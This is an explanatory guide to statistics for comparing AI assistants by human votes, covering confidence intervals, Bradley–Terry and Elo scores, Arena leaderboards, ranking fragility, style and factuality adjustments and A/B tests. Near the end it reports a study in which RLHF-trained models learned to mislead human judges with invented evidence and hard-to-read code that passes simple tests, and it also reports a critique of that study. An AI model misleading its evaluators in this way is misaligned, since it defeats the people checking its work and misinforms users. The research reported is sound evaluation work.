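The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but staff can check it by calculating B's win rate for each judge. If votes were independent, those 40 rates would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to about 22.

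Staff can also use a *bootstrap*, which doesn't require calculating the correlation. A computer draws 40 judges at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and calculates B's win rate from all of those judges' votes. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing whole judges keeps each person's votes together. Votes on a shared request also tend to agree, because four judges saw the same two answers. The computer should therefore redraw the requests as well.

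Because of the clustering, recruiting more judges helps more than asking the same judges for more votes:

| Design, with a correlation of 0.1 | Comparisons | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 judges, 10 votes each | 400 | 211 |
| 40 judges, 20 votes each | 800 | 276 |
| 80 judges, 10 votes each | 800 | 421 |
| 400 judges, 1 vote each | 400 | 400 |

With this correlation, 40 judges can never be worth more than 400 independent votes, however long they go on.

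### How many comparisons are enough

The library could have worked out the number of comparisons before it started. Suppose staff would want to know about a true win rate of 55%. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. (Statisticians call the second figure the *power* of a study.) The number of independent comparisons they need is:

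n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55 this gives 783, nearly twice what the library collected. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

With ten votes per judge and a design effect of 1.9, the required number of votes rises from 783 to about 1,490, from 149 judges. The library's actual design had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true 55%, so an interval that includes 50% is poor evidence that the two assistants are equally good.

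Staff should also decide the number of votes in advance. If they check the result every evening and stop as soon as the interval excludes 50%, they will report a difference between identical assistants far more than 5% of the time.

### One score for many systems

A win rate is enough for two assistants. With more than two, the Bradley–Terry model gives each system a score, θ, and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between two scores:

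probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_B − θ_A))

Equal scores give each system a 50% chance of winning. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so it can also be calculated from the votes. B's 220 wins to 180 give a difference of ln(220/180) = 0.20.

Most rankings convert this to Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The conversion multiplies θ by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, so B leads A by 35 points. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1,500 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

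The scores can predict how two systems would compare when nobody has tested them against each other. Suppose the library tries a third assistant, C, against B only, and C wins 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points. B is 35 points ahead of A, so C is 105 points ahead of A, and the formula predicts that C would beat A 65% of the time.

Large rankings depend on this kind of inference. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 pairs, so each pair had about 100 votes on average, but the votes were spread very unevenly. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site showed voters closely matched models more often because those are the hardest to separate. It then weighted the votes so that the scores would reflect an even mix of pairs.

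A computer finds the scores using *maximum likelihood*. It starts with arbitrary scores, calculates how probable they make each vote, and adjusts them until the votes people cast are as probable as possible. The formula then predicts exactly as many wins for each system as the system had.

### From chess ratings to Bradley–Terry

Arena at first used the chess method itself, which updates two ratings after every game:

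new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much each vote can change the scores. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 with K = 32. B wins the first vote, so B rises to 1,016 and A falls to 984. A then wins the second. Because A's predicted chance of winning was only 45%, A gains 17.5 points and finishes at 1,001.5, with B at 998.5. Each has won once, but A is ahead because its win came later.

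That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. Arena argued in December 2023 that language models are different. The site has the full history of votes, so it doesn't need to update ratings one vote at a time, and most models don't change after release, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter.

Arena had first tried to stabilise the ratings by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. This worked for the ratings but made the confidence intervals too wide. Fitting Bradley–Terry to all the votes at once gave nearly the same ranking with better intervals. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) states that if a system has a fixed true score, fitting all the votes together will converge on it as votes accumulate, while updating the score one vote at a time will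 not.

But companies can change a model behind the same name. When Arena made the switch, it separated two versions of GPT-4 it had counted as one. The older version scored 1,201 and the newer one 1,152, a gap that predicts the older version would win 57% of the time. At first, Arena could not tell whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed since that version's retirement. Arena brought it back, and after 1,000 new votes its performance had held up.

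Arena has also changed how it calculates the intervals. In 2023 it used a bootstrap. Chiang and colleagues then chose "sandwich" standard errors, which remain usable in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula isn't quite right. These standard errors describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but they don't improve the predictions if those scores fit badly. Arena, then called LMArena, later published ranking code that calculates intervals directly from a formula, which is much faster than a bootstrap.

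### Reading a real ranking

The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes Arena's scores every week with their margins of error. These are some of the text models from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for 23 to 29 November, with the win rate that each gap predicts for the leader:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
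| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |
| 27 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1483 ±8 | 7,378 | 56.3% |

The formula predicts that the tenth-ranked model would win 46 out of 100 comparisons against the first, which is closer than a reader might expect from the ranks alone.

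The top two models are 7 points apart. If the errors in their scores are independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 5²) = 11 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 4 points in Argon's favour to 18 in Carbon's. That range corresponds to a win rate for Carbon of 49.4% to 52.6%. A 7-point gap implies a win rate of 51.0%, and confirming a true lead of that size would take about 19,000 direct comparisons.

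Arena now shows a *rank spread* beside each rank, giving the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. A model's worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Carbon's interval starts at 1517, and three other models in the top ten have intervals that extend above that, so Carbon could be anywhere from first to fourth. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), in eighth place with 1502 ±8, could be as high as third.

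Checking whether two intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether the scores differ. Argon's interval overlaps slightly with that of Meta's Muse Wonder (1512 ±6), but the difference between their scores is 8 ±7.8 points, which just excludes zero. But across a ranking with 427 intervals at the 95% level, about 21 would miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues therefore also calculated wider intervals that should all contain the true scores at the same time, which a ranking strictly needs.

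Clustering presumably affects Arena less than the library. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of 2.7 each. If everyone had voted equally often and each person's votes were correlated at 0.1, the design effect would be only 1.17. But some people vote far more than others, which would raise the design effect.

In early September, according to IT之家, two Anthropic models led the ranking, Claude Fable 5 with 1507 ±5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ±4. A two-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%, and detecting it reliably would take more than 230,000 direct comparisons. By late November the two models had fallen to sixth and seventh place, although their scores had barely changed, to 1504 and 1503, because Google, Meta and Anthropic had added new models.

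Scores from different months aren't perfectly comparable either. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 May the site began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. Requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder and involve more coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate its size and remove it from the scores. The site adjusts for writing style in a similar way.

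### Differences that one score hides

Bradley–Terry assumes that one number per system is enough. In the library, B won 60% of the time among the younger judges and 40% among the older ones, which puts it 70 points ahead in the first group and 70 points behind in the second. Its overall lead of 35 points doesn't match the preferences of either group.

Tasks cause the same problem. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. Converted into points, its lead was over 580 on the Python games and about 23 on the film recommendations. Each figure is rough with only 30 requests per topic, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

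Current models' relative scores also vary by task. In IT之家's November tables, Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 25 points for text. On Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 came first, 53 points ahead of Carbon, although with a different reasoning setting. Carbon led Argon by 7 points for text in general but, according to Arena, led second place by only 1 point for requests about software and IT.

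A single score also can't represent preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose the library makes 100 comparisons for each pair of three assistants:

| Pair | Result | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60 | 50 |
| B against C | B wins 60 | 50 |
| C against A | C wins 60 | 50 |

Each assistant wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same score. The formula therefore predicts an even split for every pair, which is wrong for all three. More votes would make the equal scores more precise but wouldn't correct these predictions.

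Combining votes from people with different tastes can produce a circle even when each person is consistent. If a third of patrons rank the assistants A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

Circles can also come from noise. The win rates that Chiang and colleagues printed for 12 early models include one. Mixtral 8x7B beat GPT-3.5 51% of the time, GPT-3.5 beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time. With between 351 and 869 votes per pair, all three results are consistent with an even split, so the three models may have been equally good. Anyone who publishes Bradley–Terry scores should also publish the win rate and number of votes for each pair, so that readers can compare the predicted win rates with the actual ones.

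### How a third system can change the order of two

In 1770 the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a way of counting votes in elections. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below them. A candidate's total, the *Borda count*, is the number of times voters ranked them above another candidate.

Bradley–Terry scores are fitted so that each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs meet equally often, ranking systems by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate against the others. That average depends on which systems are included, so adding a system can change the order of two others.

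Suppose B beats A in 55 of 100 comparisons. The library then adds a new assistant, D, and compares it with each of them 100 times:

| | Wins against the other original assistant | Wins against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 80 | 125 of 200 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 115 of 200 |

Before D was added, B led A by 35 points. Now A leads B by about 25 points, and the formula predicts that A would beat B 54% of the time, although A lost 55 of their 100 direct comparisons. If the library drops D, B leads again.

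This can happen only because the votes don't fit the formula. If each assistant had one fixed strength, B, which beats A, would also have done better than A against D, and adding D would have changed nothing apart from some noise. The fit is never perfect in real rankings. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) report in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that removing an influential model can reorder many of the others, so a site can change its ranking just by retiring old models.

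Neither order is wrong. The average against the whole field gives a general idea of how good a system is. But the library has to choose between A and B, and its patrons will never use D, so it should go by the direct comparisons. Arena's scores also depend partly on how models did against systems that nobody would buy today.

### Removing a handful of votes

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with a new random sample of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few carefully chosen votes someone would have to remove to change the top model.

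They couldn't try every combination, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes from a dataset of 57,477. Instead, they used a quick approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, starting with the models closest together at the top. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader in front, then refitted the Bradley–Terry scores to check whether the order had changed. Because of this check, every change they report is real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

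| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers from web searches) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
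| MT-bench | AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If the scoring formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent.

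MT-bench was the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang and colleagues think this is likely because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, whereas the others rely on whatever visitors ask. But MT-bench also compared only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead, and the researchers found that rankings are less robust when the scores are close.

The basketball result supports that explanation, because removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team even though basketball games have definite winners and no careless voters. A ranking can therefore be fragile just because the leaders are nearly equal, even if the votes are good. The confidence intervals would often reveal such a near tie anyway.

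Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test and had to remove five votes instead of two on Chatbot Arena, and 179 instead of 18 on WebDev Arena. Each number is the size of a set of votes that works, so the smaller one is the better guide to how fragile a ranking is, provided the two teams prepared the data in the same way. Reversing votes had more effect than removing them, and three reversals were enough on Chatbot Arena. The researchers also tried to make two neighbouring models swap places at one point in each ranking, not always the top. Moving the lower model's whole interval above the other's took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as reversing the order of their scores. Removing or changing votes at random hardly affected the overall ranking.

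The number of votes needed to change the order and the margin of error can point in opposite directions:

| | B's wins | 95% interval | Votes to remove before A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library | 220 of 400 | 48.3% to 61.7% | 41 (10%) |
| A very large site | 503,000 of 1,000,000 | 50.2% to 50.4% | 6,001 (0.6%) |

The library's result would easily pass Huang and colleagues' test, but it could still be luck. The large site's result is almost certainly not luck, assuming its votes are independent, but a bias that affected just 1% of its votes could have produced it. Millions of votes remove most of the sampling error from a ranking, so its readers should worry more about such biases, including deliberate ones.

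Huang and colleagues recommend that ranking sites ask voters how confident they are, filter out requests that don't distinguish between models, and check votes more carefully. The library could also review its most influential votes. If a few surprising choices decide the result, staff can read the answers involved and ask the judges to explain their choices, but they shouldn't delete a vote just because it is inconvenient.

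### What a small lead justifies

A 7-point gap at the top of Arena's ranking is not a good reason to prefer the leader. Even if the gap is real, the leader would win only 51 of every 100 comparisons with the other model. Other differences, such as price, matter more. Arena gives a typical cost of $0.05 per task for Gemini 4 Carbon and $0.01 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is 29 points behind. The formula predicts that Carbon would win 54% of comparisons with Flash, for about five times the price. That might be worth paying for a few important documents but probably not for thousands of routine questions. It is also worth testing both models on the buyer's own requests, since a different mix of tasks can easily reverse a gap of this size.

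A small lead can justify collecting more votes, but a developer shouldn't call its model "the best" when the model's rank spread runs from first to fourth.

How strong the library's evidence must be depends on the consequences of a wrong choice. Suppose staff decide that a new contract and retraining are worthwhile only if patrons prefer B at least 55% of the time. The interval runs from 48.3% to 61.7%, so the true rate could easily be lower than 55%, and the library should keep A for now or recruit more judges. But if B were much cheaper than A, the library might only need to know that B isn't much worse. If staff would accept a win rate as low as 45% for the savings, the whole interval is above their limit, and they could switch without showing that patrons prefer B.

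## Checking whether votes reward style over accuracy

The library's staff notice that B's answer is longer than A's in 300 of the 400 pairs. If judges tend to pick the longer answer, B's 55% may have little to do with how well it helps patrons find things.

### What wins a vote

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much different qualities count. An AI model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted a formula, an extension of Bradley–Terry, that predicts votes from accuracy, length, formatting, tone and the model that wrote the answer. For a user with average tastes, it predicts how often an answer beats another that differs in only one respect:

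| Difference | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long) | 60% |
| Has a table | 54% |

Voters seem to punish badly wrong answers but care much less about smaller errors. By the same formula, an answer that scores 7 for accuracy would win slightly more than half of its comparisons with an answer that has a perfect score but is a third as long.

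The accuracy scores are uncertain. When a second AI model rated the accuracy of a sample of answers as low, middling or high, its ratings matched the first model's for about 81% of them. Scoring errors would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. They may also partly explain the estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That estimate also depends on assumptions about how tastes vary.

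Users' tastes in style vary a lot. An estimated 42% prefer answers without tables and 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers.

Formatting has a measurable effect in French too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% better odds of winning, after allowing for other formatting and for the model that wrote it. Longer answers also tend to contain more bold text, and the figure fell to 11% once the researchers allowed for length and language, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Bold text had much less effect on votes cast after several messages than after one. Perhaps the longer conversations gave voters better evidence, but people choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ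 in other ways.

Tone also matters. Arena had an AI model label the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did better than expected, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Agreeing with the user can also win votes, but sycophancy requires a different kind of test.

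### Why style sometimes deserves to win

A patron at a busy desk can find a shelf number more easily if it is in bold. One of the library's criteria, that an answer should be short enough to act on, is largely about presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned.

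Extra length can also help readers spot mistakes, up to a point. In an experiment reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. They judged medium-length answers more accurately than short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit. Very short answers presumably give readers too little to check.

So when both answers are correct, a vote for the better-presented one is valid. The library should worry about votes that B won because its answer was padded or confidently explained something false.

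### Adjusting the library's result for length

Staff can start by splitting the comparisons according to which answer was longer:

| | Comparisons | B's wins | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's answer longer | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| B's answer shorter | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 400 | 220 | 55% |

The longer answer won 60% of the time, whichever assistant wrote it. If B had written the longer answer in only half of the pairs, its expected win rate would have been (60% + 40%) / 2 = 50%, leaving it with no lead.

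A regression gives the same result and can handle several features at once. Let L be 1 when B's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The Bradley–Terry formula then gains one term:

ln(odds that B wins) = θ + γ × L

Here θ is B's lead over A after the adjustment, and γ is the advantage of being longer. The two groups of comparisons give two equations:

θ + γ = ln(180/120) = 0.405

θ − γ = ln(40/60) = −0.405

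Adding them gives θ = 0, so γ = 0.405. In Elo points, B's lead falls from 35 to 0, and the longer answer gets a bonus of 70.

The adjusted win rate has a wider margin of error than the original because half of its weight comes from only 100 comparisons. Even if the votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 44.5% to 55.5%, so B could still be as far ahead as in the raw result.

Adjusting for length uses the same arithmetic as weighting the two age groups. The age weights matched the library's real users, but the length adjustment describes a hypothetical B that writes the longer answer only half the time, not the B that patrons will use.

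### Style control on Arena

Arena's version of this adjustment is called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in August 2024 with four features: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. They measured each difference relative to the total:

length difference = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

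A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. This makes sense because readers would hardly notice the gap between the longer answers.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. When Arena later added tone and emoji to the formula, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Other sites make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long answers take to load.

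An adjustment for style that suits one kind of request may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models answered from web searches, so it went back to showing unadjusted scores by default in its search ranking while it studied the difference.

Controlling for style can change a ranking greatly. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found that fully adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

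### When an adjustment removes real quality

If B's answers are longer because they add which branch has the book and when it closes, patrons prefer them for that information, and adjusting for length hides the benefit. If they are longer because B restates the question and ends by offering more help, the adjustment removes a bias. Both explanations fit the same 400 votes, so a regression on length alone cannot show which is correct.

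Arena adapted its method from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which corrected for length in a test scored by an AI judge. That paper calls length an "undesirable mediator", meaning a way for a system to gain votes that shouldn't count. After the correction, the test's results better matched Arena's ranking, which didn't yet adjust for style. This suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than people did, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to favor them.

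Li and colleagues accept that longer answers may be better, for example when an answer to a hard problem explains its reasoning. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjustment improves rankings by comparing them with capability tests that don't use votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. These differences could be due to chance, and the index didn't cover some of the models that moved furthest. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the adjustment brought the ranking closer to capability. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and saying what the adjustment removes.

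To separate the two explanations, the library could take 100 pairs in which B's answer was longer and have an editor shorten B's to the length of A's, keeping every fact a patron needs. New judges would then compare the shortened answers with A's, while another group compared the originals. If B does as well as before, the extra words weren't why it won votes. If B does worse, judges were probably rewarding length itself. If the editor often can't shorten an answer without losing something useful, the library shouldn't adjust for length.

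### Arena's factuality audit

Adjusting for style, even when done well, doesn't show whether the answers are true. On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*. Visitors have to switch it on because it is still not the default.

Arena drew a random sample of comparisons. It split each answer into claims and kept those that someone could check on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about a president's age, but not one about whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then searched for evidence and gave each claim a probability of being true. Arena corrected these probabilities using a set of claims it had already established to be true or false. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison on accuracy, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

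| | Ordinary text requests | Requests answered with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons audited | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Comparisons with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

An answer usually makes several claims. At 87% accuracy per claim, half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false one if errors were spread evenly (1 − 0.87⁵ = 50%). The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult subjects. Models were least accurate on legal and government matters.

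Arena also needed a rule for answers that make no checkable claims:

| Checkable claims | Result on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | The higher average wins |
| One answer makes some, and they are true overall | Tie |
| One answer makes some, and they are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither answer makes any | The comparison doesn't count towards accuracy |

A model therefore never loses on accuracy by saying nothing. Arena relies on the human votes to penalise unhelpful answers.

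The final score combines votes and accuracy, with accuracy weighted at 25%. With only two assistants, it is a weighted average of their win rates on each. Suppose B wins 55% of the library's votes but only 40% of the comparisons on accuracy. Its combined win rate is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%, so B still leads slightly. The assistants would tie if accuracy were weighted at one-third, and A would lead at any higher weight.

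Across the models on Arena, preference correlated positively but weakly with accuracy. Giving accuracy more weight raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models or left them unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models stayed the same or fell, while those of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Arena also found that the Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most accurate, although voters had come to prefer newer ones. All these developers have released new models since, so a buyer would need the current figures.

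The weak correlation is a good reason to measure accuracy separately, but it doesn't mean voters ignore errors. Many votes are on requests where facts matter little. Also, under the rule for abstaining, a model that provides very little information can score well on accuracy but badly on preference, which lowers the correlation.

### What the audit can miss

The AI systems that do the checking can only be as reliable as their sources. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study in which researchers checked chatbot conversations by hand, mentions "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. An AI agent that finds such a figure in several reputable sources will probably mark it as true.

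The restriction to claims that can be checked on the web matters even more to the library. When the patron asked for newspapers from the 1920s, A correctly sent her to the microfilm in the basement. If no website mentions the microfilm, the audit would leave out A's claim. Suppose B made four checkable claims: the database's name, that it is free, that it works from home and that it covers the 1920s. Only the last is false, but it is the one that mattered to the patron. Averaging gives it the same weight as the others, so B's claims count as true overall and the comparison is a tie, even though only A's answer leads to the newspapers.

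The checkers can also be too strict. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes them as "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to rank on accuracy alone. Most people would prefer a detailed answer that is 90% true to a completely true answer with almost no information, except when the stakes are very high.

The 25% weight is therefore a value choice. Arena wanted a weight large enough to keep inaccurate models away from the top while still reflecting what people like. A hospital might reasonably choose 80%, and someone who wants help with birthday poems might choose zero. Arena has published how scores change with the weight, though in July visitors couldn't set their own weight in the ranking.

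### Confident answers and missed errors

Well before Arena's audit, researchers had evidence that people overlook errors in confident answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid judges rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

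In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, and collected judgements of 1,500 answers. They also checked 300 examples carefully themselves for each type of error. The paid judges missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers' own checks found fewer. (Cautious answers were often shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.)

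Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, because judges may perceive good answers as more assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence because the researchers controlled the tone, but they relied on their own fact-checking, and the models are now old. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

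If judges reward convincing errors, training on their judgements could produce more of these errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using two reward models for the reading task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

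Training raised the share of outputs that people accepted as correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more often correct. People also accepted far more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
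| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tried.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. It reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given even the shortened passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

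Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in the set-up that used Arena votes and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human judges, so they haven't shown that the trained model would no longer mislead people. They also consider the general risk plausible. The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but they illustrate what can happen when the reward comes from a source without access to the facts. A patron who votes on an answer about newspapers without opening the database has a similar lack of information.

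### Checking the winning answers

To find out whether its votes favoured wrong answers, the library can have people with enough time and the right sources check a sample of the answers. In the hand-checked conversations from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 9 of the 12 answers with factual claims contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Twelve answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that even a small check can find problems that the votes don't reveal.

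Staff draw 100 comparisons at random and give the winning answers to librarians, who open every source and look up every book in the catalogue as it stood when the assistant answered. They count an error if it would have sent the patron to the wrong place or cost them a wasted trip. They note smaller slips, such as a publication date that is a year out, separately. Suppose they find this:

| | B's winning answers | A's winning answers |
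|---|---|---|
| Checked | 55 | 45 |
| Would have misled the patron | 14 (25%) | 5 (11%) |
| Correct where it mattered | 41 | 40 |

B's lead shrinks from ten wins to one when we count only wins with correct answers. The two error rates differ by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so the difference could still be due to chance. But it is large enough to justify checking another 100 or 200.

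The librarians shouldn't know which assistant wrote an answer or whether it won. Hosking and colleagues gave judges some answers to the wrong question, and the judges marked these as less factual, even though an off-topic statement can still be true. This is probably the halo effect, which could also make a librarian too lenient with an answer they know patrons liked. Checking one claim at a time also helps, because the librarian doesn't have to form an opinion of the whole answer first.

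Staff should have some of the losing answers checked too, because if both answers were wrong, the judge had no correct one to choose. The most informative pairs have one right answer and one wrong one, as with the mathematical questions on which Arena's voters chose correctly 74% of the time. If the library's patrons choose correctly only 55% of the time, their votes contain almost no information about accuracy, and staff should use the librarians' checks to compare accuracy instead. If B's errors are mostly about old newspapers, the library could ask the supplier to correct them, or it could send requests about old newspapers to a librarian.

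## Using signals from live use

The library's judges compared answers on a screen, but none of them had to use an answer to find the microfilm in the basement. If the library lets some patrons use B for their ordinary requests, staff can see what happens after a patron reads an answer, which is when a judge would have voted.

A patron with a deadline has more reason to check an answer than a volunteer does. She may ask a follow-up question, correct the assistant ("No, the Whitby paper"), give up halfway, or come back the next week with another request. A judge in a rating session has agreed to stay until the end, so she still votes on an answer that would otherwise have made her close the window.

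One big disadvantage of live use is that the patron sees only one assistant's answer, so nobody knows what she would have done with the other answer. If staff let patrons choose the assistant, the keener patrons would probably try B first, and B would look better because of who was using it.

### Running an A/B test

An A/B test solves this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two versions and comparing what they do. Random assignment spreads enthusiastic users, hurried users and hard requests roughly evenly across both groups.

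Staff first decide whether to randomise patrons, conversations or single requests. Randomising conversations gives more data, but one patron might then use assistant A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and if she returned on Friday, nobody could tell which assistant was the reason. The library should randomise patrons by card number, so that each keeps the same assistant throughout. It should also count patrons rather than conversations in the analysis, because ten conversations with one person are not independent.

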